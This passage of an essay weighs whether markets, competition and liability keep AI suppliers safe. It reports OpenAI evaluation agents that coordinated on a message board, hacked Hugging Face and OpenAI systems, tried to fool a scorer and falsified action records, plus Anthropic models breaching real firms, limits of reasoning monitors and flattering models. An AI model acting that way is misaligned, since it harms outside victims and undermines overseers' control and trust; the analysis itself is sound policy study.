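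The trouble had started two months earlier, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 12 May, during training, one AI agent left a note for others on a shared internal service. Agents that were supposed to work separately began to use the service as a message board, and on 26 May one of them got onto the internet. An OpenAI team observed both behaviours in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, and that staff traced it to the message board but decided that the evaluation could continue. On 4 July the agents overloaded the service and it crashed. The security team rebuilt it, which wiped the message board, but the people in charge of that response did not know how much the agents had been communicating. The tests resumed, and by 8 July the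 agents had a new board.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, took full control of at least one, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and used other people's accounts on several other services.

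Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI got in touch as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected its own data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). By then the agents had begun attacking OpenAI's internal systems, where they read 956 stored secrets. An alert on those systems on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate. It connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. This came nine days after the agents first ran code at Hugging Face, and about eight weeks after OpenAI's own staff first saw an agent on the internet without permission.

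OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, to examine what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. About 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

The investigators also corrected OpenAI's explanation for the attack. OpenAI (2026) first said, on 21 July, that the models had gone to Hugging Face for the test's solutions. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation, the agents had worked out within four hours how to produce the hidden string for any task. But they had read the published description of the test and concluded that the automatic scorer would also check whether they had obtained the string honestly. They most often said they joined the attack to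 learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so breaking into another company did not raise the agents' scores.

This complicates the idea that makers choose values by choosing rewards. OpenAI controlled the scoring, but the agents acted on a mistaken belief about it from a paper. Training had also pushed them in the wrong direction. OpenAI found that in one earlier training run, agents had increasingly probed the systems around them for hidden files and evaluation code, and that the rewards had reinforced this. One agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software, but it broke into where the original was stored, copied it and received a high score.

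ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed on the board. Agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier things as they reasoned longer. That fits the objection about roughly right values, since more searching turned up more bad plans. OpenAI now says it is training its models to stop or ask for help when a task looks impossible.

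### Anthropic's search of its own records

Anthropic found three similar incidents when it searched its own records. It began the search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and had identified all three within a day, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. In each, a Claude model had reached the internet during a cybersecurity test and entered a real organisation's systems. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic told the organisations on 27 July. On 30 July it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), in which it encouraged other AI companies to search their own records.

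Anthropic's first search missed a case from January, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another outside system. The company did not discover this until August. It had used AI agents to search some 141,000 records of tests in which a model might have reached the internet, Infosecurity Magazine reports. It then widened the search to 481 million records and found no other cases. Anthropic blamed the incidents on a mistake that had given the models internet access, Reuters reported. The company was also worried about the models themselves, especially the recklessness of Claude Mythos 5, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. Meta has said that its models also hacked real systems during testing before release, Axios reports.

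According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed. That is about one run in 23,500. If such failures occur independently, a company that does a thousand runs has about a 4 percent chance of seeing at least one, and it needs about 70,000 runs for a 95 percent chance. Yet a model that did a million comparable tasks daily would fail about 43 times a day. The rate in ordinary use is presumably much lower, because these tests asked the models to attack something and a set-up mistake gave them the opportunity. Hanson's tests in unusual situations would have to be very numerous or well aimed to find faults this rare.

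### When a model knows it is in a test

Three Anthropic models mistook real companies for part of a fictional exercise and attacked them. Testers usually worry about the opposite mistake, that an AI will recognise a test and behave better than it would in use, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did when their software detected an emissions check. Paganini (2026) notes in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* that the three models behaved differently from one another when they came across evidence that the targets were real. A supplier can make its tests more realistic so that models take them seriously, but a model that has seen hundreds of realistic fake companies has some reason to treat the next real one as fake too.

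OpenAI's agents knew that something was scoring them, and some also knew that they were attacking an outside company. One wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and continued. Others wrote that the attack was unethical and took no part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Another agent stopped because it had no permission to harm real infrastructure, but resumed when a different agent posted "GO" on the message board. Testing that agent alone would probably have shown it to be cautious. To learn how their AIs behave in groups, suppliers have to test them in groups, and there are far more possible groups than agents.

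Written reasoning of this kind is one of suppliers' best sources of evidence. Models like OpenAI's work through a problem in text before they act, and a second AI can read that text and raise an alarm. OpenAI already monitored many of its training runs this way, but not the tests in which the incident happened. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI had used hindsight to make its monitor better at catching these kinds of behaviour. OpenAI also warns that future incidents may not resemble this one.

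The method also depends on models writing down what they are actually doing, which they mostly did in this incident. Greenblatt reports that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They were motivated to deceive the scorer, though, and in more than 7 percent of the transcripts they had falsified the record of an action. The falsifications investigators saw were trial runs and easy to spot. If a supplier trained its models until the alarms stopped, the models might behave well or might have learned to write harmless-looking reasoning, and the monitor would raise no alarms in either case.

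Customers can see much less than this, only the finished product and whatever its supplier chooses to publish. OpenAI's report on the incident left out the instructions it had given the agents, as Forlini points out, so outsiders can't judge how far those instructions encouraged them. The outside investigators could study only the agents' behaviour in connection with the attack, not OpenAI's safeguards or planned remedies, and almost all of their data came from 7 to 13 July. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to be able to trace misbehaviour back to particular training runs and check whether a company's remedies would work, which METR says could take weeks or months.

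### Did the system work?

Hanson could fairly cite the summer of 2026 as an example of the process he described. The attack did limited damage. Hugging Face stopped it without OpenAI's help, and OpenAI admitted responsibility within a day of finding out. A competitor then searched its own records, found similar mistakes and published them. OpenAI paused some of its training, moved staff to safety work and began monitoring the reasoning of its strongest models in every test that lets them use tools. The company had learned things about groups of agents that would have been hard to guess in 2023, when Hanson argued that controls work best when people design them for systems they already have.

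There is also good evidence that suppliers can steer the products they sell. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily its models would compromise the systems around them. Adding ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran without these. They were still trying to pass a test, so they had not undergone the radical change of goals that Hanson thinks owners would be sure to notice.

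The critics can point to how slowly suppliers detected these incidents and acted on them. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs in May, June and early July but let the tests continue, and the victim detected the attack before OpenAI did. Anthropic had evidence of its first incident for about seven months and started looking only because a rival had been embarrassed. The incentives that Hanson relies on were already in place. OpenAI had strong reasons to avoid a scandal and owned monitors that could have prevented this one, but it had not switched them on for some of its most dangerous tests. Hanson assumes that suppliers monitor in detail because monitoring is cheap, but OpenAI now describes its new controls as a significant cost that has delayed its research.

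Customers played no part in this. Nobody outside OpenAI could buy the model that did most of the damage, so no customer could complain about it or switch to another. Hugging Face had not chosen the model and could not have tested it, but still had to repair the damage. OpenAI also suffered delays and a breach of its own systems, but it had decided to run the tests.

Suppliers fixed faults quickly once they knew about them, which favors Hanson's case, but they learned about them late and partly by luck, which favors the critics'. OpenAI took about eight weeks to understand what its agents were doing, even though they crashed a shared service, set off alarms and wrote out their plans in plain language. Once one agent had found a way to get data out of Hugging Face, hundreds of others were using it within hours. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity behind a severe alert if they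 can't show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. That would have been fast enough to stop most of what happened in July, but stopping a similar incident would depend on the agents again writing down what they are doing.

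## Does competition reward safe AIs or wear safety down?

A supplier that finds a fault in its AI has to decide how much to spend on fixing it and how long to delay the product. Hanson expects competition to push suppliers toward the safer choice. His fourth premise is that those who make mistakes mostly bear the consequences, and if that holds, the safer product should sell better.

Competition can reward safe AIs. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, set out the usual reasoning about product safety in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). If an unsafe product hurts its buyers, and they know how safe each product is, they will refuse it or pay less for it. Suppose a careless AI bookkeeper makes mistakes that cost the firm using it $1,000 a year. A careful one makes none but costs $600 a year more to supply. A firm that knows this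 will buy the careful one even if no law requires it, because it will be $400 a year better off.

With small changes to the example, the careful supplier loses the sale. If $700 of the damage falls on the firm's clients, who can't recover it, the firm would pay $600 to save $300. If the firm can't tell the two products apart, and expects a supplier's claim of carefulness to be true half the time, it will pay at most $500 extra, which doesn't cover the careful supplier's costs. And if moving its records to another supplier costs more than the mistakes do, the firm will put up with the mistakes.

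Customers also have to know that an alternative exists. In a survey of people who use AI assistants, *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) found that 98.9 percent had heard of ChatGPT and 95.8 percent of Google's Gemini, but fewer than half recognised Perplexity or DeepSeek. A small supplier with a safer assistant would first have to pay to become known.

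### Who bears the harm, and who can see it

Buyers who want safe products for themselves sometimes protect other people too. Askell and colleagues mention a brake fault in some Volkswagens that endangered both drivers and pedestrians, so drivers' demand for good brakes also protected pedestrians. With some AI products, the interests of users and outsiders don't overlap in this way. When someone uses an AI to make a sexual image of a person without their consent, the user gets what he wanted and only the person in the picture suffers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives this as a typical market failure, and adds that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are spread across many people, delayed or hard to trace.

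Having many suppliers makes it easier for a buyer to get harmful help, because he needs only one of them to agree. If each supplier independently had a 10 percent chance of being lax, a fraudster would have a 41 percent chance of finding at least one lax supplier among five, and an 88 percent chance among twenty. Suppliers that sell to banks and hospitals have good commercial reasons to refuse him, since those customers don't want to buy from a company known for helping criminals, but a supplier without such customers doesn't have those reasons.

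Poor information is a problem even for buyers who want safety and would bear the harm themselves. Askell and colleagues compare AI with aviation software, which passengers cannot check. Waiting to see which systems fail is a poor method if some failures are irreversible. The supplier may not know how safe its product is either, and an overconfident supplier will spend too little on safety without intending to cheat.

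Quirke and colleagues go further and argue that leading AI companies have incentives to under-evaluate and under-report risks so that they can release models sooner. Customers can't rely on what a model says about itself either, because in a test they cite, called DarkBench, models misrepresented their own abilities and their advantages over competitors. They propose independent "judge" models that score other models on qualities such as accuracy, bias and legality, so that customers can choose by those scores. This would help with faults that show up in a model's answers, but it would do much less to reveal how hundreds of agents behave together over several weeks, which was the problem at OpenAI in 2026.

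### Products that please

Customers can know what a product does, like it, and still be worse off for using it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that healthy competition did not prevent the spread of addictive content and the recommendation algorithms that serve it, and that relying on the market for AI safety could fail in the same way. People disagree about how much harm those algorithms do, but few would measure users' welfare by how long they spend on a feed.

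*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, quotes the parents of a boy named Adam, who had confided his suicidal thoughts and plans to an AI chatbot. They believe his death was avoidable. Their belief does not establish what part the chatbot played, but the case shows why a supplier can't assume a conversation is helping a user just because he continues it.

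OpenAI made a milder version of this mistake with a very large number of users. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people and endorsed their bad ideas. Users complained and posted examples, and three days later OpenAI began to withdraw the update. OpenAI said it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, and that this had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

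Hanson's supporters can point out that the correction took only days and needed no regulator. But customers in the trials had given the faulty update good ratings, and the fault was easy to catch because anyone could post a screenshot of absurd praise. A model that agreed with its users slightly too often might have earned the same ratings and stayed on sale.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training an AI to win over an audience makes it less honest. Two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news articles. They had explicit instructions to stay truthful. For each item, a model wrote competing versions, and 20 people with different biographies, simulated by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. Training then made the model more likely to write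 as it had in the winning versions. In one of the two training methods, the model also learned to predict what the audience would say about each version. GPT-4o then checked new messages for false claims and other harmful content.

The table shows the results for the method that used the audience's comments. A trained model that was no better than the untrained version would win 50 percent of contests against it.

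| Task and model | Contests won after training | False messages before | False messages after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |

Falsehood rose in five of the six rows, all except Llama's social media posts, but the evidence is uneven. The 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing in El and Zou's summary is Llama's increase from 2.28 to 2.60 percent, or about three more pitches in a thousand. They ran the GPT-4o check three times, and in two of the runs the rate was 2.54 percent both before and after training, so this rise could easily be noise. The evidence is much stronger for Qwen's false social media posts, which nearly tripled, and all three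 runs showed an increase.

The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people who had an age, sex, education, income and type of home area but no biography. Averaged across both models and both training methods, misrepresentation in sales still rose by 18 percent, false claims in election messages didn't change, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

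Real people preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches to the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 percent, so the persuasion carries over to humans, at least when they read a pitch without seeing the product. In one of El and Zou's examples, a trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, although the description it was given didn't mention the material. A real buyer could have returned the case or left a bad review, but neither was possible in the experiment. The experiment therefore probably exaggerates how much a shop that depends on repeat customers gains by lying. It is a better guide to one-off sales and elections.

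The seller of the watch case pays for such an AI and may be very satisfied with it. Competition among AI suppliers would then give him better pitches, whether or not they were honest. Suppliers can refuse this kind of business, and OpenAI sometimes does. Its service rejected El and Zou's attempt to train GPT-4o-mini because the job concerned elections. They met no similar restriction on training models to sell products or attract attention.

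### Do buyers pay for safety?

When people can see exactly what they are getting, some will pay for protection. In an experiment on AI that adapts to its user's personal data, *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) let participants bid for a label guaranteeing that no data would leak. The average bid was close to the protection's theoretical value, and people who used the personalised AI tended to bid more than that. This supports Hanson's view, but the experiment met the conditions for a working market almost perfectly, because the buyer would have suffered the leak and the label removed all doubt. The paper warns that many real labels can't give so strong a guarantee. Nobody can yet honestly guarantee that an AI agent will never break into another company.

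Willingness to pay also rises with trust. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey about handing everyday tasks to AI agents, found that each additional unit of trust in AI multiplied the odds of being willing to pay a monthly fee by 1.52. That would raise a 50 percent chance to about 60 percent. Among people willing to pay, trust did not significantly affect the amount. A supplier can earn trust by making its product safer, but also through advertising or a pleasant manner. The median monthly fee people would pay was $8.99 for help at work and only $2 for mental health and emotional support, which leaves little to spend on testing in an area where bad advice can do great harm.

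Researchers have mostly asked buyers about the kinds of safety that are easy to describe. *Platform Choice* offered respondents pairs of imaginary subscriptions that differed in price, whether staff read the conversations, whether the supplier trained on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. Shoppers can compare plans on all of these, but plans don't list the chance that an agent will exceed its instructions, so suppliers have less to gain from reducing it.

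### Racing to the precipice

A supplier may also neglect safety because it fears coming second. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of this in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's ability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its ability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise there is a disaster.

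A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1. When µ is high, differences in ability usually decide the race, so a team gains little by cutting safety.

Suppose two teams compete with µ at 1.5 and e at 1, and neither knows its own ability or its rival's. Both start at full safety. If one cuts its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by 0.01 divided by 1.5, or about 0.67 points. Winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0, so the team gains 0.67 points in expected value. It loses 0.5 points, because the cut adds a one-point risk of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The team therefore comes out ahead by cutting safety, and so does its rival. As safety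 falls, winning is worth less because the winner's project may end in disaster. At 75 percent safety, a further one-point cut gains 0.67 × 0.75, or 0.5 points, which equals the loss. Both teams stop there, and the chance of disaster is 25 percent.

In general, when the teams know nobody's ability, they settle at a safety level of µ divided by e times the number of teams, or at full safety if that comes to more than 1. With five teams, each wins only a fifth of the time, so each worries less about the risks it would run as the winner. Safety falls to 30 percent. The chance of disaster also depends on what the teams know:

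| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 25% | 70% |
| Only its own ability | 50% | 75% |
| Everyone's ability | 52% | 75% |

Giving teams more information usually raises the risk of disaster. A team that knows it is weak will take more risks. When everyone's ability is public, the leading team can see exactly how much safety it can maintain without letting the second team overtake it. When e is 1, its safety level equals its lead, so a team ahead by 0.3 runs a 70 percent risk of disaster.

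In the model, the closest races are the most dangerous, which is a problem for Hanson because his scenario needs suppliers of similar ability. But adding competitors can lower the risk. If µ is 10 and each team knows only its own ability, the chance of disaster is 1.3 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

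The figures depend heavily on the model's assumptions. Teams compete for one prize, and each chooses its safety level once. There are no customers, so safety has no commercial value, and there are no courts. The level of enmity, e, also matters a great deal. If e is 0.5 instead of 1, two teams that know neither their own ability nor each other's choose full safety, and the risk disappears. In an ordinary market, a supplier whose rival launches first can still sell its own product next month, which suggests a fairly low e. But e is much higher for a start-up that will go bankrupt unless it wins the next round of customers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that AI start-ups probably face this pressure to survive, despite their high valuations.

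The model also shows a gap in Hanson's fourth premise. Each team suffers fully from any disaster it causes but still takes the risk, because it also loses if a rival wins. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which making the catastrophe worse does not deter players from racing if the winner takes nearly everything and the catastrophe would hit all of them alike. The prospect of harm deters a supplier only if the supplier can avoid the harm by being careful, and no supplier can avoid a disaster that a rival might cause anyway.

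Some later work is more optimistic that information about rivals can reduce risk. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms that keep advancing a technology until they decide to stop for good. Each advance raises a firm's own profits but adds to the risk of a disaster that would wipe out both firms' profits. If another month of work would raise a firm's future profits by 2 percent and carries a 1 percent risk of disaster, the firm continues. Once the monthly risk reaches 2 percent, it would rather stop if its rival stops too. If each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, neither goes past that point. If they find out only after a long delay, both may continue until the disaster happens, because each expects the other to continue.

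The two results are compatible. Knowing how capable a rival is can encourage a firm to take risks, while knowing that the rival has stopped makes it safer for the firm to stop too. Fudenberg and Koh also find that even a firm without competitors would accept some risk for profit.

### Can suppliers race to the top?

Drug companies are also in a hurry, because the first to sell a new treatment can make a fortune, but they don't generally compete by skipping safety trials. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers already penalize drug makers for unsafe products. Together these pressures set a minimum safety standard that companies meet while competing. Askell and colleagues also doubt that being first is always so valuable in AI, since a company that enters a market later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes.

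A simple example shows how such a floor works. Suppose two suppliers earn 8 each if both are careful and 4 each if both are careless. If only one is careless, it earns 10 and the careful one earns 2. Each earns 2 more by being careless, whatever the other does, so both are careless and earn 4. Now suppose fines, damages and lost customers cost a careless supplier 3. Being careless now earns a supplier 1 less, so both are careful. But the floor weakens when faults are hard to see. If outsiders notice only half of the carelessness, the expected cost falls to 1.5, and both suppliers go back to being careless.

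Askell and colleagues add that profit is not the only motive. People who work at AI companies care what their products do to others, and this will usually make companies more careful than the theory predicts.

Competition might even raise safety standards above the legal minimum. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, gives three ways this could happen: suppliers have a reason to look for faults in each other's systems, to publish safety research to look more responsible than their competitors, and to build safer systems if customers want them and can tell the difference. Forethought doesn't claim to know whether these effects outweigh the pressure to hurry. Some are also more reliable than others. A supplier has good reason to look hard for faults in a rival's product, but one that wants to appear responsible could publish a lot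 of research and still skip an expensive test if outsiders wouldn't notice.

Fear of a scandal gives suppliers another reason to be careful. An expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks* says developers will want to avoid an "AI Three Mile Island", a reference to the 1979 accident at an American nuclear power station, because of the backlash from the public and regulators. The backlash would probably hit the whole industry, so every supplier has a reason to want its rivals to be careful, but the supplier at fault would bear only part of the damage. If ten suppliers shared the loss equally, the careless one would bear a tenth of it.

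There is little direct evidence on whether suppliers' safety work gets better or worse as competition increases. The *International AI Safety Report* says that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that evidence of their long-term effectiveness is limited. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* says most competing AI firms are putting off the problem of catastrophic risk until they reach it, and concludes that "competition is driving a race to the bottom". That may be right, but overconfidence could also lead a firm to put off the problem, even if it had no competitors.

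In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants race each other by choosing repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe one moved him 1.5 steps and earned a higher immediate payment. Unsafe choices also added to the player's own risk of a setback if he won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

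Neither raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent nor players' general attitude to risk significantly affected how often the 338 players chose the unsafe option, although the researchers had predicted both effects. The researchers then explored the data for other patterns, and the clearest was that players copied each other. In the fullest analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after the rival had made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but that result was weaker and depended on how the data were analyzed.

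Findings from this kind of search need confirming in a new experiment, and people risking a small payment in a game may not act like the heads of AI companies. Still, players copied safe choices as well as unsafe ones, and were more likely to switch to the safe option when their rival had just chosen it.

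## Can law keep suppliers and their AIs from harming others?

A careful supplier can compete with careless rivals only if those rivals lose money by being careless. Customers can penalize a careless supplier by leaving, but a stranger whose computers an AI agent breaks into usually has to sue. Hanson's fifth premise relies on such lawsuits, and on insurance to ensure there is money to pay damages. Most of these lawsuits fall under tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than broken contracts, from car crashes to faulty ladders.

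Liability law is meant to prevent harm as well as compensate victims. A supplier that expects to pay for the damage its AI does will count that damage as a cost before it releases the AI. How much it then spends on preventing harm depends on the liability rule that courts apply.

### Paying for carelessness or paying for harm

Under negligence, a supplier pays only if its failure to take reasonable care caused the harm, while strict liability makes it pay for the harm however careful it was.

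Suppose an AI agent does $10 million of harm to outsiders in an average year. Monitoring the agent's reasoning costs $1 million and prevents $5 million of the harm, and most suppliers already do it. Delaying each release for extra tests costs $2 million and prevents another $3 million, but no supplier does it. The table shows what a supplier would pay in total for care and damages if courts regard monitoring as reasonable care and don't ask about delay.

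| Precautions | Harm that remains | Total cost under negligence | Total cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | $5 million | $10 million |
| Monitoring | $5 million | $1 million | $6 million |
| Monitoring and delay | $2 million | $3 million | $5 million |

With no liability, a supplier that cares only about profit does nothing to prevent harm. Under a negligence rule, it monitors but takes no further precautions, because it owes nothing for the $5 million of harm that remains. Under strict liability, it also delays. It would still turn down a precaution that cost $2 million and prevented $1 million of harm, which is better for society.

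A court could get the same result from negligence by ruling that a reasonable supplier would have delayed. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, doubts that courts would examine the decision to release a system. His essay *Your AI Breaks It?* compares AI with driving. If he runs someone over in his SUV, the court will ask whether he was drunk, texting or speeding. It won't consider whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. Similarly, he expects courts to check that an AI supplier had done the usual tests, but not whether anyone should have released a system that nobody understood.

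Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, consider negligence law more useful. Courts treat a failure to follow an industry's safety practices as strong evidence of carelessness, so when most suppliers adopt a new precaution, the rest have a legal reason to follow. But the most careful suppliers get little reason to improve.

American courts apply strict liability to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives or keeping wild animals. Weil would add training and deploying frontier AI. Judges would weigh how large the risk is, how far care can reduce it, and how valuable and common the activity is. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI could conceivably qualify, since few firms develop it and the risks may be unusually large. But they note that courts are reluctant to add to the list, and that this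 kind of strict liability usually ends once a dangerous object leaves its maker's control. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*) that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they regard AI as socially useful.

Product liability is stricter than negligence in some respects. A manufacturer is liable for injuries caused by an item that differs from its intended design, even if its inspections were excellent. But an AI's faults are usually in the design itself, and for design faults the injured person generally has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury. Weil says in Filan's podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* that this is hard to show when nobody knows how to build a safe system.

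Weil's main argument for strict liability rests on the same ignorance. A regulator has to know which precautions work before it can require them. Under strict liability, the state only has to recognise harm after it happens, and suppliers, who know most about their systems, have to work out how to prevent it. Weil doesn't expect this to hold back useful AI, because suppliers and customers will carry on as long as the benefits to them exceed the damages. This overlooks products that benefit people who never pay for them. A supplier whose AI helped to find a cheap antibiotic would be liable for all the harm the system did but earn only a small part of what the discovery was worth.

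Under either rule, somebody also has to pay. Axios describes an Australian case in which a user asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class. The user, the firm that built the agent, the developer of the underlying model and the company that hosted it may all have contributed to the harm. According to Weil, a victim in most American states can collect the full damages from any one of the responsible parties, who must then divide the cost among themselves. That favours victims, and it gives a large developer a reason to care about what smaller firms build on its model.

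### When the harm is larger than the firm

Suppose a firm worth $100 billion is about to release an AI with a 1 percent risk of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the firm can't pay more than it has, so it expects to pay at most 1 percent of its worth, or $1 billion. If a $5 billion precaution would remove the risk entirely, the benefit to society would be twenty times the cost, but the firm would lose at least $4 billion by taking it. Doubling the possible harm to $20 trillion wouldn't change the firm's incentives, since it would be bankrupt in either case.

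Lawyers call a party judgment-proof when it is too poor to pay for the full harm it causes. The term usually describes uninsured drivers and shell companies, but every firm is judgment-proof in a large enough disaster. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that some judges have also limited damages for very large harms because they thought enormous liability unfair or bad for society.

The people who run the firm would suffer in a catastrophe too, but this deters them much less than it should. Weil gives the example of a company with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world and a 50 percent chance of making $100 billion. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, so the owner's expected loss from his or her own death is $10. The expected loss across eight billion people is $80 billion, which exceeds the expected profit of $50 billion even without counting future generations.

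Compulsory insurance solves part of the problem. Take a start-up worth $50 million that has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $5 billion of harm. Without insurance, its expected liability is only $500,000 a year, because it can't pay out more than it is worth. If the law requires it to hold $5 billion of cover, an insurer that understands the risk will charge at least $50 million a year. The start-up then has to make its product much safer, find investors willing to fund the premium, or stop.

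An insurer also provides a second opinion on a system's risks. Suppliers can be overconfident, and Weil expects insurers to be more cautious because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. A regulator could then decide how much cover each system needs instead of just allowing or forbidding it. But car insurers set their prices from millions of past accidents, and no insurer has a comparable record for AI catastrophes. An insurer can also go bankrupt, so, like a supplier, it has a weak incentive to worry about losses larger than its capital.

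For the firm worth $100 billion, insurance adds little. Weil says that policies currently tend to stop at around $10 billion, roughly the cost of a thousand deaths at the value regulators put on a life. His original proposal assumed that insurers might cover up to $1 trillion. Some insurers have instead moved toward covering less. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording to exclude generative AI from ordinary business liability policies. A business that uses AI may therefore have no cover for harm from its AI unless it buys a special policy.

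### Hanson's formula

Hanson and Weil both try to get round the limit by charging suppliers more for harms that are small enough to pay for. Hanson proposed his scheme in *Foom Liability*, a 2023 post on Overcoming Bias, as a compromise that would cost little if foom was very unlikely and do a lot of good if it wasn't. He argues that foom needs so many things to go wrong together that there should be many near misses for every full case. For example, an AI might try to hide its plans and fail, or escape its owner's control but be unable to do much afterwards. If suppliers have to pay heavily for near misses, they will try to avoid them, and most of what they do will also make the worst case less likely.

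Hanson would apply strict liability to certain harms involving AI, require insurance, and set the damages with a formula:

D = (M + H) × F^N

D is the amount the supplier owes, and H is the harm to the victims. M is a fixed sum above zero and F a multiplier above one, both set by lawmakers. N is the number of the following conditions that contributed to the harm:

- the AI was improving itself;
- it acted as an agent;
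- it could do a wide range of tasks;
- it deceived people intentionally;
- its owner monitored it negligently;
- its values changed greatly;
- it fought its owner for control of itself;
- it stole property from people other than its owner.

Suppose M is $10 million, H is $1 million and F is 2. If none of the conditions contributed, the supplier owes $11 million. If three contributed, it owes $88 million, and if all eight did, it owes about $2.8 billion. With F at 3 instead of 2, it would owe about $72 billion if all eight contributed.

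The formula includes M because a near miss may do almost no damage. If an AI tried to escape and did only $10,000 of harm, and all eight conditions applied, its supplier would owe about $2.6 million with the multiplier alone and about $2.6 billion with M included. But M also applies to trivial cases. An AI that wrongly cancelled someone's $1,000 holiday would cost its supplier just over $10 million even if none of the eight conditions applied, so lawmakers would have to define the covered harms narrowly.

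Victims would also have a reason to provoke an accident if they could collect billions for an injury worth $1 million. In a note added in 2024, Hanson suggested giving much of the money to a wider group.

Yudkowsky, who rarely likes proposals short of a shutdown, said of Hanson's scheme that if it "were enforced worldwide, I could see it actually helping". Worldwide enforcement would be hard to achieve. A supplier could move to a country without the scheme, and a court may be unable to collect from a developer whose assets are all in another country.

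Weil thinks Hanson's formula is arbitrary. He objects that it gives every condition the same weight, and that many of the conditions are matters of degree. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 illustrates his objection. OpenAI's models were clearly acting as agents, and they took credentials and private code that belonged to others. A court that counted only those two conditions would multiply the damages by 4. The agents had also tried to deceive an automatic scorer, OpenAI had left its monitors off, and the models could do a wide range of tasks. Counting these three conditions as well would raise the multiplier to 32. Hanson wanted a formula to give judges and juries less discretion, according to Weil, but this one still leaves them a good deal.

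### Weil's punitive damages

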